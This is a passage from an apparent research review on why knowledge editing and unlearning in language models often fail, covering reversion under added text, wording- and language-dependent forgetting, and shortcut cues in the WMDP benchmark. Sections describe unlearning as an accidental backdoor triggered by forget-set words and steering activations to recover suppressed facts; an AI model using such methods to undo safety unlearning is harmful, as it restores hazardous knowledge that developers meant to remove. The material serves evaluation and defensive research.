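Some of the reported success of editing also came from lenient scoring. In a common procedure called teacher forcing, the test supplies the earlier tokens of the right answer while the model predicts the next one. Gu and colleagues found that this raised AlphaEdit's score from 78.0% to 96.2%. It also raised the score of the unedited model, which had never been taught the new answers, from 18.1% to 45.7%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues measured a success rate of 38.5% under more realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports, and identified teacher forcing as the most serious flaw in the earlier tests.

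### Text that brings back the old answer

An edit can also fail when other text comes before an unchanged prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but reverts to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains it. For example, they edited a model to name Donald Trump as president of the United States, then put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt.

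They measured reversion in two ways:

$$\text{OM}=E\big[f'(a\oplus x)=o\big],\qquad \text{OP}=E\big[P(o\mid a\oplus x)>P(o^*\mid a\oplus x)\big]$$

Here f′ is the edited model, a ⊕ x is the added text followed by the prompt, o is the old answer and o* is the new one. OM is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer, and OP is the share in which it assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one.

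In Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit, OM was 72.5% after a Wikipedia summary, 68.2% after repetition and 34.5% after a question. With ROME, it was 55.0%, 61.7% and 38.4%. OP was usually a few points higher. Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which the old answer had already returned under ROME, MEMIT or an older editor called MEND, so the results show that reversion happens with many methods, but not how common it is among edits in general.

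Xie and colleagues traced the reversions to two parts of the model. In the earlier layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. In the later layers, certain attention heads wrote the old answer into the final position. Switching off the heads that did this most strongly in a ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads clearly contribute, but the old answer was still more probable.

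The researchers then split each head's output matrix into separate directions and kept those that raised the old answer's probability most. In one head, the top 5% of directions pointed to the old answer in 64.4% of cases and to the new one in 4.5%. This is weak evidence that the head stores the old fact, because the researchers had selected those directions for favouring the old answer.

Xie and colleagues describe the heads as adding the model's original knowledge, but the heads might just be copying the old answer from the prompt. The repetitions and questions contain that answer, and a Wikipedia summary about it will normally name it too. The token heads that Feucht and colleagues studied can copy a word from earlier text whether or not it matches the model's stored knowledge. The tests measured what the late heads write but not which positions they read. A simple control would be to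 repeat "German" before the Darrieux prompt. If the edited model then output "German", the added text would be overriding the edit without recovering a stored fact.

Copying may not fully explain the results. In a smaller test, with only 50 examples, Xie and colleagues took models that had unlearned a topic and used an automatic search to find strings that made them answer again. Late heads were again involved, even though such a string need not contain the answer.

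### Golf spheres

A similar fault in image generators has a clearer cause. These models convert a prompt into one vector per token, and attention layers read the vectors while the model forms the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices in those layers, using nearly the same objective as a locate-then-edit method:

$$\min_W\ \sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

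Here W₀ is the original matrix, cᵢ is the vector for an unwanted concept, cᵢ* is the vector for a harmless substitute, and cⱼ is the vector for a concept to keep. Some unlearning methods for language models redirect concepts in a similar way.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, found that UCE's published code takes only the last token of a phrase as the concept. When they used the code to replace golf balls with spheres, it changed "ball" but not "golf". The generator then behaved as if the prompt said "golf sphere", and it often still drew golf balls. An image classifier recognised them in 56% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, down from 99% before the edit. The rate for cassette players fell from 78% to 12%. The rates for chain saws, garbage trucks and French horns fell to zero, even though their names also have two words.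 In those names, the last word may carry enough of the meaning for the edit to work.

Zhang and colleagues then changed every token in the phrase, and the measured rate fell from 12.0% to 2.0%. They report these figures for golf balls, but their main results give 56.0% for golf balls and 12.0% for cassette players. The accompanying figure for damage to other concepts also matches cassette players, so the improvement was probably for cassette players.

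Whichever object it was, the researchers kept the editing method the same, changed only the choice of tokens, and most of the failure disappeared. The work on language models lacks this kind of test. But the choice of tokens doesn't explain every failure of UCE. In a newer generator, FLUX, UCE left churches in 63% of the pictures, even though "church" is a single word, so there was no separate first word for the edit to miss.

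### Cars after the removal of vehicles

An edit can cover the whole phrase and still miss other names for the things it describes. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad categories such as "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion, then prompted the model for members of those categories, such as "car" or "red car". They tested six erasure methods, including UCE, on 11 categories, and used a classifier to check whether the erased category still appeared in the images.

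Before the edit, 95.7% of the pictures for the vehicle prompts showed a vehicle, and afterwards between 91.6% and 95.4% still did. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. The largest drop was for kitchen objects, from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%. The unedited model received the same prompts, so the comparison shows that most of the erasures had little effect.

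This is expected from UCE's objective, which changes what the model does with the vector for "vehicle" and affects "car" only as far as the two vectors are similar. The edit may never have removed the model's information about cars, so the model probably didn't rebuild an erased concept when prompted with "car". A developer who wanted to remove all vehicles would consider the edit a failure, but one who only wanted to block the word might not.

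Erasing a specific object worked better. When Saha and colleagues erased an object such as a car and asked for variants like "small red car", the object appeared in 23% to 34% of the pictures, compared with 93% before the erasure. Erasing the variants as well helped only if the researchers erased them one after another. After they erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches.

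### Newer editing methods

The developers of the nine methods don't seem to have published a direct reply to Liu and colleagues, and no newer edit is known to pass both the negation test and the true-or-false test. Several papers from 2026 do address related faults.

In the negation problem, an edit ignores a word that matters, such as "not". *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes nearly the reverse, where an edit requires words that don't matter. When a method trains a model on a passage instead of a single short fact, the update can tie the fact to the surrounding text, so that the model can't recall it without that text. The paper's remedy, COIN, trains the model to make the same predictions with more or less of the preceding text.

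Richer training text may help with both. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports that medical edits often generalise poorly when they teach only the answer, but generalise better when the model trains on an explanation it generated. This fits Liu and colleagues' criticism that the usual objective does little to make the model use the rest of the sentence. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests its edits with prompts that cast doubt on the new answer, including one that restates the old fact, much as Xie and colleagues did.

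Other work has moved away from the locate-then-edit approach. Yang et al. (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, report that fine-tuning a well-chosen part of the model outperforms earlier editors and can sustain 100,000 edits without harming general abilities. That is a large advance in scale, but a model could retain 100,000 edits and still recall each one only in a familiar wording. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that edits made both with and without the least-squares objective left models less certain of their answers when the prompts varied, so dropping that objective may not be enough.

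One alternative is to supply the new fact from an external store when it is relevant to a question, without changing the weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), such retrieval-based methods remained effective under both single and repeated edits. They suit a developer who wants the model to give an updated answer, but they don't remove the old fact from the weights.

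## Unlearning that holds for one wording and fails for another

Like knowledge editing, unlearning uses examples with particular wording, in this case the text of the forget set. How far the forgetting extends to other wordings depends partly on the training objective.

### What the objectives reward

Refusal tuning trains the model to answer questions about the target with a refusal such as "I don't know". Its loss doesn't measure whether the model still holds the facts, so the model can satisfy it by learning to refuse anything that looks like a training question. A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), also makes the original answer less likely relative to the refusal.

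Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the log probability of every token in the forget set, and since a log probability can fall without limit, it keeps changing the model long after the answer has become unlikely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

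$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,E\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability in the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a hyperparameter. With r = π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the loss on one example is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), and its slope with respect to log π_θ is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Training starts with r = 1 and a slope of 1, as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the slope falls to 0.18 once the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. SimNPO, a simpler version, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer. All of these methods lower the probability of particular tokens, so they can succeed by making those tokens unlikely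 near the subject's name.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations at one layer instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\alpha_f\,E\lVert z^f_\theta-cu\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,E\lVert z^r_\theta-z^r_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the activations on forget-set tokens, z^f, towards a fixed random direction u scaled by c. The second keeps the activations on the retain set, z^r, close to those of the original model. The weights α set the balance. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the first term in two. Leaving out a constant factor, for m tokens with mean activation z̄,

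$$\frac1m\sum_j\lVert z_j-cu\rVert^2=\lVert\bar z-cu\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2$$

The first part of RMU's loss moves the average activation to the random target, and the second makes all the activations the same. Suppose an invented author's father was a florist and mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, later layers receive the same vector whichever parent a question is about, so the model has to give the same answer for both. RMU's loss doesn't include the answer, so the unlearning can't become tied to answer tokens. But the model still has to detect when to produce the random vector, and the characteristic words of the forget set are an easy cue.

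### From "1947" to "A"

Ye and colleagues tested most of these objectives on facts about 200 famous people, which the models had learned in pretraining. They asked for the same kinds of fact using plain questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts, multiple-choice problems, and questions whose answers the model had to spell out character by character. The table shows the percentage by which the right answer's probability fell in Llama 3. The figures in brackets are for people the model was supposed to remember.

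| Method | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58.1 (48.1) | 34.0 (29.1) | 5.7 (5.3) | 19.2 (13.9) |
| DPO | 48.9 (33.0) | 27.3 (20.4) | 4.4 (1.2) | 11.6 (6.1) |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 (8.4) | 49.0 (21.0) | 20.0 (8.3) | 14.6 (4.2) |
| NPO | 46.8 (6.4) | 53.4 (21.3) | 19.6 (6.9) | 17.3 (5.3) |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 (3.5) | 59.6 (7.8) | 24.5 (3.1) | 28.7 (1.8) |

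Refusal tuning becomes less effective as the question format differs more from the one used in training. The figures in brackets also show that, on plain questions, answers about other people became almost as unlikely as answers about the targets. The model seems mostly to have learned to refuse questions about people, and it stopped doing so when the questions were multiple-choice.

Gradient ascent and NPO were applied to running text, and their forgetting carried over well from questions to fill-in-the-blank prompts, but not to multiple choice. Unlearning the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947" lowers the probability of "1947" after text about King, but not the probability of the label "A" when 1947 is option A. If the model still retrieves the year internally, it can match the year to an option and output that option's label.

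Percentages from different formats aren't quite comparable, though. With four options, a model that knew nothing would still give the right label a probability of about 25%, and more if the wording gave the answer away. Dropping from 71.5% to 25% would be a fall of 65%, so gradient ascent's 20.0% is nearly a third of the largest fall one could expect. The spelled-out answers are better evidence that the training was tied to specific tokens, because a model can't easily spell a name or a date by luck. The question and answer are the same as in the plain format and only the output tokens differ, yet gradient ascent's effect drops from 42.5% to 14.6%.

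The pattern was less clear in Mistral, the other model tested. NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.5% for people in the forget set, but also by 71.6% for people outside it, so it had mainly damaged the model's ability to spell things out.

### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should target the model's recognition of the person, because that stays constant across formats. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, changes the output matrix of one MLP so that "Stephen King" produces the representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump.

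They run five sentences that mention King through the model and average the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of the name, giving k. They also average the hidden states for King and for Trump, h_f and h_t. From 100,000 Wikipedia entries they compute a projection P that removes the directions other text uses. Their solution for the weight change Δ simplifies to this effect on any input x:

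$$\Delta x=\frac{k^\top P x}{1+k^\top P k}\,(h_t-h_f)$$

If an input lies wholly in the protected directions, Px = 0 and its output doesn't change. When x = k and kᵀPk is large, the fraction is close to 1, so the output shifts by almost the whole difference between the two people. The calculation takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

The altered Llama 3 said that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that King's family had settled in Queens. In the table, redirection suppresses the targets most in every format and does the least damage to answers about other people in all but one. The drop still depends on format, at 71.5% on plain questions but 28.7% when the model spells out the same answers. Multiple choice shows well under half of the possible forgetting, even after allowing for guessing. Mistral's drops varied similarly, from 59.0% on questions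 to 18.7% on multiple choice.

One variant mapped King to a vector optimised to make the model refuse. It beat the standard version on some tasks, but its performance varied more between formats and was best on plain questions. Both versions made the edit in the same place, so changing the target alone can bring back some of the dependence on format.

The method also has a surface trigger, the activation at King's name, and it works best in fairly shallow layers. If a question refers to King only as the author of *Carrie*, the model may not work out who that is until after the edited layer, and the redirection would then fail.

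### Two sets of questions about one claim

A more direct test is to train on some questions about a fact and then ask different ones. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using claims from scientific papers in OLMo's training data. They wrote up to eight questions per claim (multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion-reason), kept those that OLMo 3 could answer, and split them into two non-overlapping sets.

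Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. It lowered OLMo's exact-match score on the first set of computer science questions from 94.2% to 58.2%, but the score on the second set fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns and leave the claims in place.

Their results for Llama 3 don't all fit that conclusion. After NPO with a retain term on the first set of medical questions, the score on that set fell from 71.9% to 26.7%, and the score on the untouched second set fell from 56.5% to 15.4%. Accuracy on claims from the papers' references rose slightly, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer such questions. But its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to wider damage to the model. How far the same objective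 affects questions outside its training set can therefore differ greatly between models.

*TULIP* (2026) reports that the forgetting scores of NPO and SimNPO also drop sharply when questions about invented authors are rephrased. It reports that forgetting does carry over to rephrased questions with its own method, which changes hidden states at the layers where the answer becomes readable.

### Forgetting in 174 languages

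Translation changes more of the surface than paraphrase does. For their benchmark of 174 language-script pairs, published in September 2026, Skow and colleagues taught facts about invented authors to three families of small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3), in 27 languages per family and one language per model. They then made each model unlearn some of the facts in the language in which it had learned them. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of what the model had gained in that language. Their measure of what remains elsewhere is residual access:

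$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}$$

Each p is the average likelihood of the right answer. U is the unlearned model, FT is the model before unlearning, and O is a model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. If these likelihoods are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, then R is 0.25, and the unlearning has removed 75% of the access. A removal above 100% means the answer has become less likely than in a model that never learned it. The table gives the average removal in per cent, and its last column gives the residual access in the worst language.

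| Method | Same language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

Translating only the question recovers little of the erased knowledge on average. Translating the answer too recovers much more under SimNPO and RMU. For SimNPO, this fits the idea that training makes particular answer tokens less likely, since a translated answer consists mostly of other tokens. The result is more surprising for RMU, because its loss doesn't single out the answer. Gradient difference leaves the least knowledge recoverable, but at 110.5% it overshoots, which may reflect general damage to the model's answers in other languages.

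Unlearning was often least effective in a widely spoken language. Of the 70 models unlearned with RMU, 27 retained the most access to the unlearned knowledge in Russian, and ten in English.

### One language, two scripts

In the benchmark's Hindi example, unlearning with romanised questions (in Latin letters) barely affected the same question in native script. The answer's likelihood there fell from 0.984 to 0.955. Even if a model that had never seen the fact gave the answer a likelihood as high as 0.5, residual access would still be 94%.

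Skow and colleagues repeated this one-question comparison on 318 facts in 16 runs, with two model families and training in each script. Unlearning suppressed an answer more when training and test used the same script than when they used different ones, by 6.05 units of log likelihood for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. For SimNPO, this means that unlearning reduced the answer's likelihood by a factor several hundred times larger when the scripts matched (e^6.05 ≈ 424).

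These results are hard to reconcile with the average removal of more than 90% for translated questions, but the experiments differed. The Hindi runs stopped after a fixed 100 updates instead of at a matched level of forgetting. Half of them also unlearned in a different script from the one in which the model had apparently learned the facts, whereas the main benchmark used the same language for learning and unlearning. The romanised questions also contain scholarly accents, as in "Mujhē batāiē", so Hindi as people usually type it in Latin letters might behave differently. Still, the gap between matched and crossed scripts is too large to attribute to noise, and the answers were in native script throughout, so the removal here depends on the form of the question.

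### Which paraphrases get through

Skow and colleagues also ranked nine types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO. A type won a comparison if it made the right answer more likely than another type did on the same question. Changing a modal verb won 67.6% of comparisons and came first in all three model families. Moving information into or out of a subordinate clause won 58.8%, and changing the sentence type, for instance from a question to a request, won 58.1%. Changing the word order came last, at 41.7%.

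This ranking mostly reflects which wordings already worked best before unlearning, rather than loopholes that unlearning opened. Modal verbs won 77.7% of comparisons before unlearning, more than they did afterwards, and word order was already near the bottom with 37.6%. The largest rise was for paraphrases that reorganise the whole sentence, from 37.3% to 44.2%. In one example, the right answer had a likelihood of 0.827 after unlearning when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", against 0.621 for a version that began "What is the full name". Without the likelihoods from before unlearning, we can't tell how much of that gap unlearning caused.

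### The cost of covering every language

One remedy is to unlearn in every language, which Skow and colleagues tried on models that had learned the facts in six. After unlearning in English alone, 55.3% of the answers across the six languages still revealed the full fact. Unlearning in all six lowered this to 13.7% but raised the share of gibberish from 3.1% to 16.9%. The main harm from adding languages was to the quality of the text, since the likelihood of retained answers fell by about as much with all six (0.130) as with English alone (0.129). Skow and colleagues say that training in all languages does more damage to retained facts, but that is true only in comparison with the best set of three languages, where the likelihood fell by 0.105.

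The best three languages cut full leaks to 19.6%, but finding them requires trying the alternatives. COVER, the paper's selection method, is meant to choose a good set in advance. It selects languages in which the model represents harmless sentences much as it represents their translations in other languages. Compared with the average choice of three, it reduced residual access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3%. This is useful when translation is expensive, but considerable access remains in the languages left out of training.

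### Harmless questions that contain the wrong word

Unlearning can also affect questions it wasn't meant to affect. Dang and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity material from the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, then gave it ordinary MMLU questions in which they had replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The term has no bearing on the right answer and, if anything, makes the question easier. The original model's score rose slightly. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For NPO and DPO, it shows the more fragile of the two versions tested.

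| Model | MMLU | With "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option | The same, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

A single irrelevant word lowers RMU's score by almost ten points. The scores of NPO and DPO drop far more, with DPO falling to the level of random guessing. So keyword sensitivity isn't unique to RMU, even though RMU's loss makes the mechanism easiest to see.

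Dang and colleagues interpret this as an accidental backdoor. In a deliberate backdoor attack, someone adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger with a chosen output, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. RMU's forget term has the same structure, with forget-set tokens as the trigger and the random vector as the output. The retain set here was ordinary Wikipedia text, which probably gave the model few chances to learn that a word like "SARS-CoV-2" can be harmless. If they are right, a larger c should make the trigger more disruptive, and accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as c increased.

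The same account would explain why removal can hold for one wording and fail for another. If the knowledge is still there and certain words trigger its suppression, a question that avoids those words should get an answer. The "SARS-CoV-2" test doesn't show this, because it only adds a trigger to questions the model is supposed to answer. RMU's 91.1% average removal on translated questions is also hard to explain if the triggers are exact tokens, unless names and technical terms that stay the same in translation cause much of the suppression.

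The proposed fix adds a small random vector δ to the original model's activations on the retain set and trains the model to match this noisy target. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to the kind of disturbance a forget-set word causes. The fix recovers much of the lost accuracy (last column), and RMU's score on the hazardous questions stays low (29.8% with noise, 28.2% without it, and 54.4% before unlearning).

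The theory behind the fix is weaker than the results. Dang and colleagues derive the probability that the noise-trained model rejects a forget-set word's effect:

$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g^{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and g^per and g are the gradients of the loss with and without the word. More noise raises P, but never above one half. The derivation also assumes that the trained model's activations contain the noise. When RMU measures its loss at the layer where the noise goes in, the average retain loss is the usual one plus a constant, because δ has mean zero. The benefit would then have to come from the randomness of individual training steps. The fix leaves the hidden knowledge in the model, and the repaired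 models relearn it faster than the others.

### Suppression that crosses languages

Forgetting can spread between languages that look nothing alike, so unlearning doesn't block only the wordings it trained on. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 facts in Turkish about invented authors. The model then answered 99% of the questions in Turkish but only 11% in English. When they used DPO to make it reply "I don't know" to the English questions about certain authors, its score on the Turkish questions about those authors fell by 55 points.

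Part of this could still be a surface effect. English and Turkish share an alphabet, so an author's name probably looks much the same in both, and the model may have learned to refuse when it sees the name. Unlearning in German, which also uses Latin letters, lowered the Turkish score by 29 points, while unlearning in Chinese and Russian, which use other scripts, lowered it by 17 and 16. These smaller drops are a better guide to how much unlearning transfers through meaning. Scores for retained authors changed very little, so the model hadn't become more likely to refuse in general.

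Transfer between languages also depends on the direction. In a model taught in English, unlearning in German lowered the English score by 17 points out of 93, and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 7, which is within the margin of error. Lizzo and Heck likewise found asymmetric transfer in three model families. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested six methods on Llama 3.1 in ten languages. Forgetting was incomplete when it was meant to cover every language, yet it spread to other languages when it was meant to stay in one. If removal were tied to wording, one would expect the incomplete forgetting but not the unwanted spread.

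Spreading across languages doesn't mean that the knowledge has gone, however. Xiang and colleagues took the taught model and made a copy unlearn a *different* group of authors. The average difference between the two models' activations on English questions gave a direction g for each layer. They then subtracted it from the activations of the original unlearned model at a few layers:

$$h'=h-\alpha\lVert h\rVert g$$

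This restored over half of the lost English answers in Qwen and around 90% of the lost knowledge in Gemma 2, along with some answers in the other languages. The direction came from other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts, and random vectors of the same size recovered much less. The researchers tuned the strength α on the forgotten questions themselves, so the figures are an upper limit on what this method recovers. But even a partial recovery shows that the recovered facts had survived the unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO gave the same pattern, so the method isn't only undoing a trained refusal.

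The researchers attribute the suppression to the later layers, because earlier activations stayed similar before and after unlearning. That evidence is weaker, because their similarity measure is high even for unrelated questions, and another analysis separated the activations of the original and unlearned models on Chinese questions as early as layer 10. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also concludes that hidden representations still contain the knowledge after the outputs stop showing it.

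The unlearned models seem to have acquired a signal that responds to the subject, sometimes through its name, and suppresses the answer in several languages at once. How widely the signal responds varies with the model, the objective and the script. Neither a list of blocked wordings nor a partial removal of meaning describes this behavior well. The answers that steering failed to recover may be gone, or may need a different steering direction.

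Most of the evidence for wide transfer comes from facts that researchers had recently taught the models, often in a single language and from a small set of questions. The models learned the scientific claims and the facts about famous people during pretraining, and forgetting these usually transferred less to formats unlike the one used in training. Wording may not be the whole reason, because the pretraining data probably gives Stephen King's year of birth in thousands of different sentences, and training on a few passages could suppress one copy of the fact and miss others.

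## Right answers guessed from wording alone

After a fact is removed from a model, the model sometimes still answers correctly because the wording reveals the answer. A model that had never learned the fact would also get these questions right, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the removal missed some knowledge.

### Names that suggest the answer

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with an imaginary quiz. A contestant correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language was French, but wrongly says that Daniel Ceccaldi's was Italian. Ceccaldi was French but had an Italian-sounding name. The contestant was apparently guessing from names, so the right answer about Marais is poor evidence of knowledge. BERT gave the same two answers. Of five French-speaking actors, it got only Marais right, answering Italian, Albanian, Spanish and English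 for the others.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed questions from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, in two steps. They first dropped every question whose subject contains the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Then, for questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they asked BERT where each part of the person's name is common, and dropped the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second.

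Dropping easy questions could lower any model's score. For comparison, Poerner and colleagues also ran BERT with each name replaced by a single vector for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia, so that the model couldn't use the name's spelling. This version scored 29.1% on the full set of questions and 28.2% on the reduced set, so most of BERT's loss seems to come from losing the helpful names. BERT may still have known some of the facts in the dropped questions, since the filter only finds questions where a right answer is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

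### Recall and guesswork inside the model

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for a difference inside the model between remembering a fact and guessing it. They used three tests to sort completions from GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 into four groups.

| Group | Answer is the right type of thing | Answer is stable across rewordings | Answer doesn't rest on cues in the wording |
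|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the question. To collect heuristic answers, the researchers asked about invented people, since the model can't have memorised anything about them, and kept the stable answers that a name or the question's phrasing suggested. For exact recall, they kept stable, correct answers that had no such cue and were about subjects popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact.

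They then traced the answers by adding noise and restoring activations, as ROME does. Only exact recall depended clearly on the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. For heuristic answers, no single position stood out. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect on heuristic answers.

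If this holds more widely, an edit to those middle layers could delete the model's knowledge of where Astrid Lindgren was born, and the model could still answer "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues didn't test any removals. Their heuristic group also mixes guesses based on names with guesses based on the question's phrasing, such as answering "London" whenever the question contains "was born in". Guesses based on phrasing hardly depend on the subject, which may explain part of the result.

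The study also complicates earlier accounts of how models recall facts. Of 1,209 prompts used as examples of known facts in influential tracing work, 510 contained cues that made a heuristic answer likely. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average tracing result looked much like that for exact recall, although the other two-thirds of the mixture behaved differently. A small classifier trained on the tracing results identified the right group 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In principle, a tester could use a similar classifier to check whether an answer that survives the removal of a concept looks like recall.

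### WMDP and its shortcuts

The most widely used test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to dangerous information, to avoid publishing the information itself (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The first version had 4,157 questions, and the current one has 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability.

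Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They warn that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A model can also score well without knowing the facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three large models the answer options for the biology questions without the questions themselves. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%) correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably responding to many of the same cues.

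One cue is length. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% according to O'Brien and colleagues, and 42% according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The latter also found that options such as "All of the above" are usually right, and that a small Gemma model tended to choose them wherever they appeared. That model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. It still answered 39 of those correctly in every order when the question was removed. Some of the 39 may be luck, because a model that arbitrarily favored one option in every order would be right about a quarter of the time. Even so, the model would still answer them correctly if the knowledge being tested were perfectly removed.

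Other answers echo the question's wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives a harmless example from the cybersecurity section, which asks what the "-max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a program for testing software. Someone who has never heard of LibFuzzer can work out from the flag's name that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

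Training a model on false information can even raise its score. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the WMDP scores of models that had seen little of the real material. The false papers are unlikely to have taught the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological terms to exploit cues in the answer options.

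### What a model without the knowledge would score

Suppose that a model has none of the tested knowledge, always answers the 405 guessable questions correctly, and picks at random on the other 868. Its expected score is

$$\frac{405+0.25\times 868}{1273}=\frac{622}{1273}\approx 48.9\%$$

which is almost twice the usual chance rate. This assumes that the tested model can use every cue that the three large models used, and that the remaining questions contain no cues at all. It also assumes that the large models relied on cues and not on biology. They may have worked out what a question was from its options and then answered from knowledge, which an ignorant model couldn't do.

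O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment provides a check. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with related biology filtered out. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical guesser | 48.9 | 100 | 25 |
| Unfiltered data | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
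| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models missed many of the guessable questions but beat chance on the rest, where they may have used weaker cues or general biology that the filter left in. For a model of this size without the filtered knowledge, about 40% is a better estimate of the expected score than either 25% or 49%. If the expected score were 49%, filtering could have lowered the unfiltered model's score only slightly, but it lowered it by about 12 points.

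The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how much knowledge seems to have survived. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score s and the share it knows are

$$s=k+(1-k)g,\qquad k=\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

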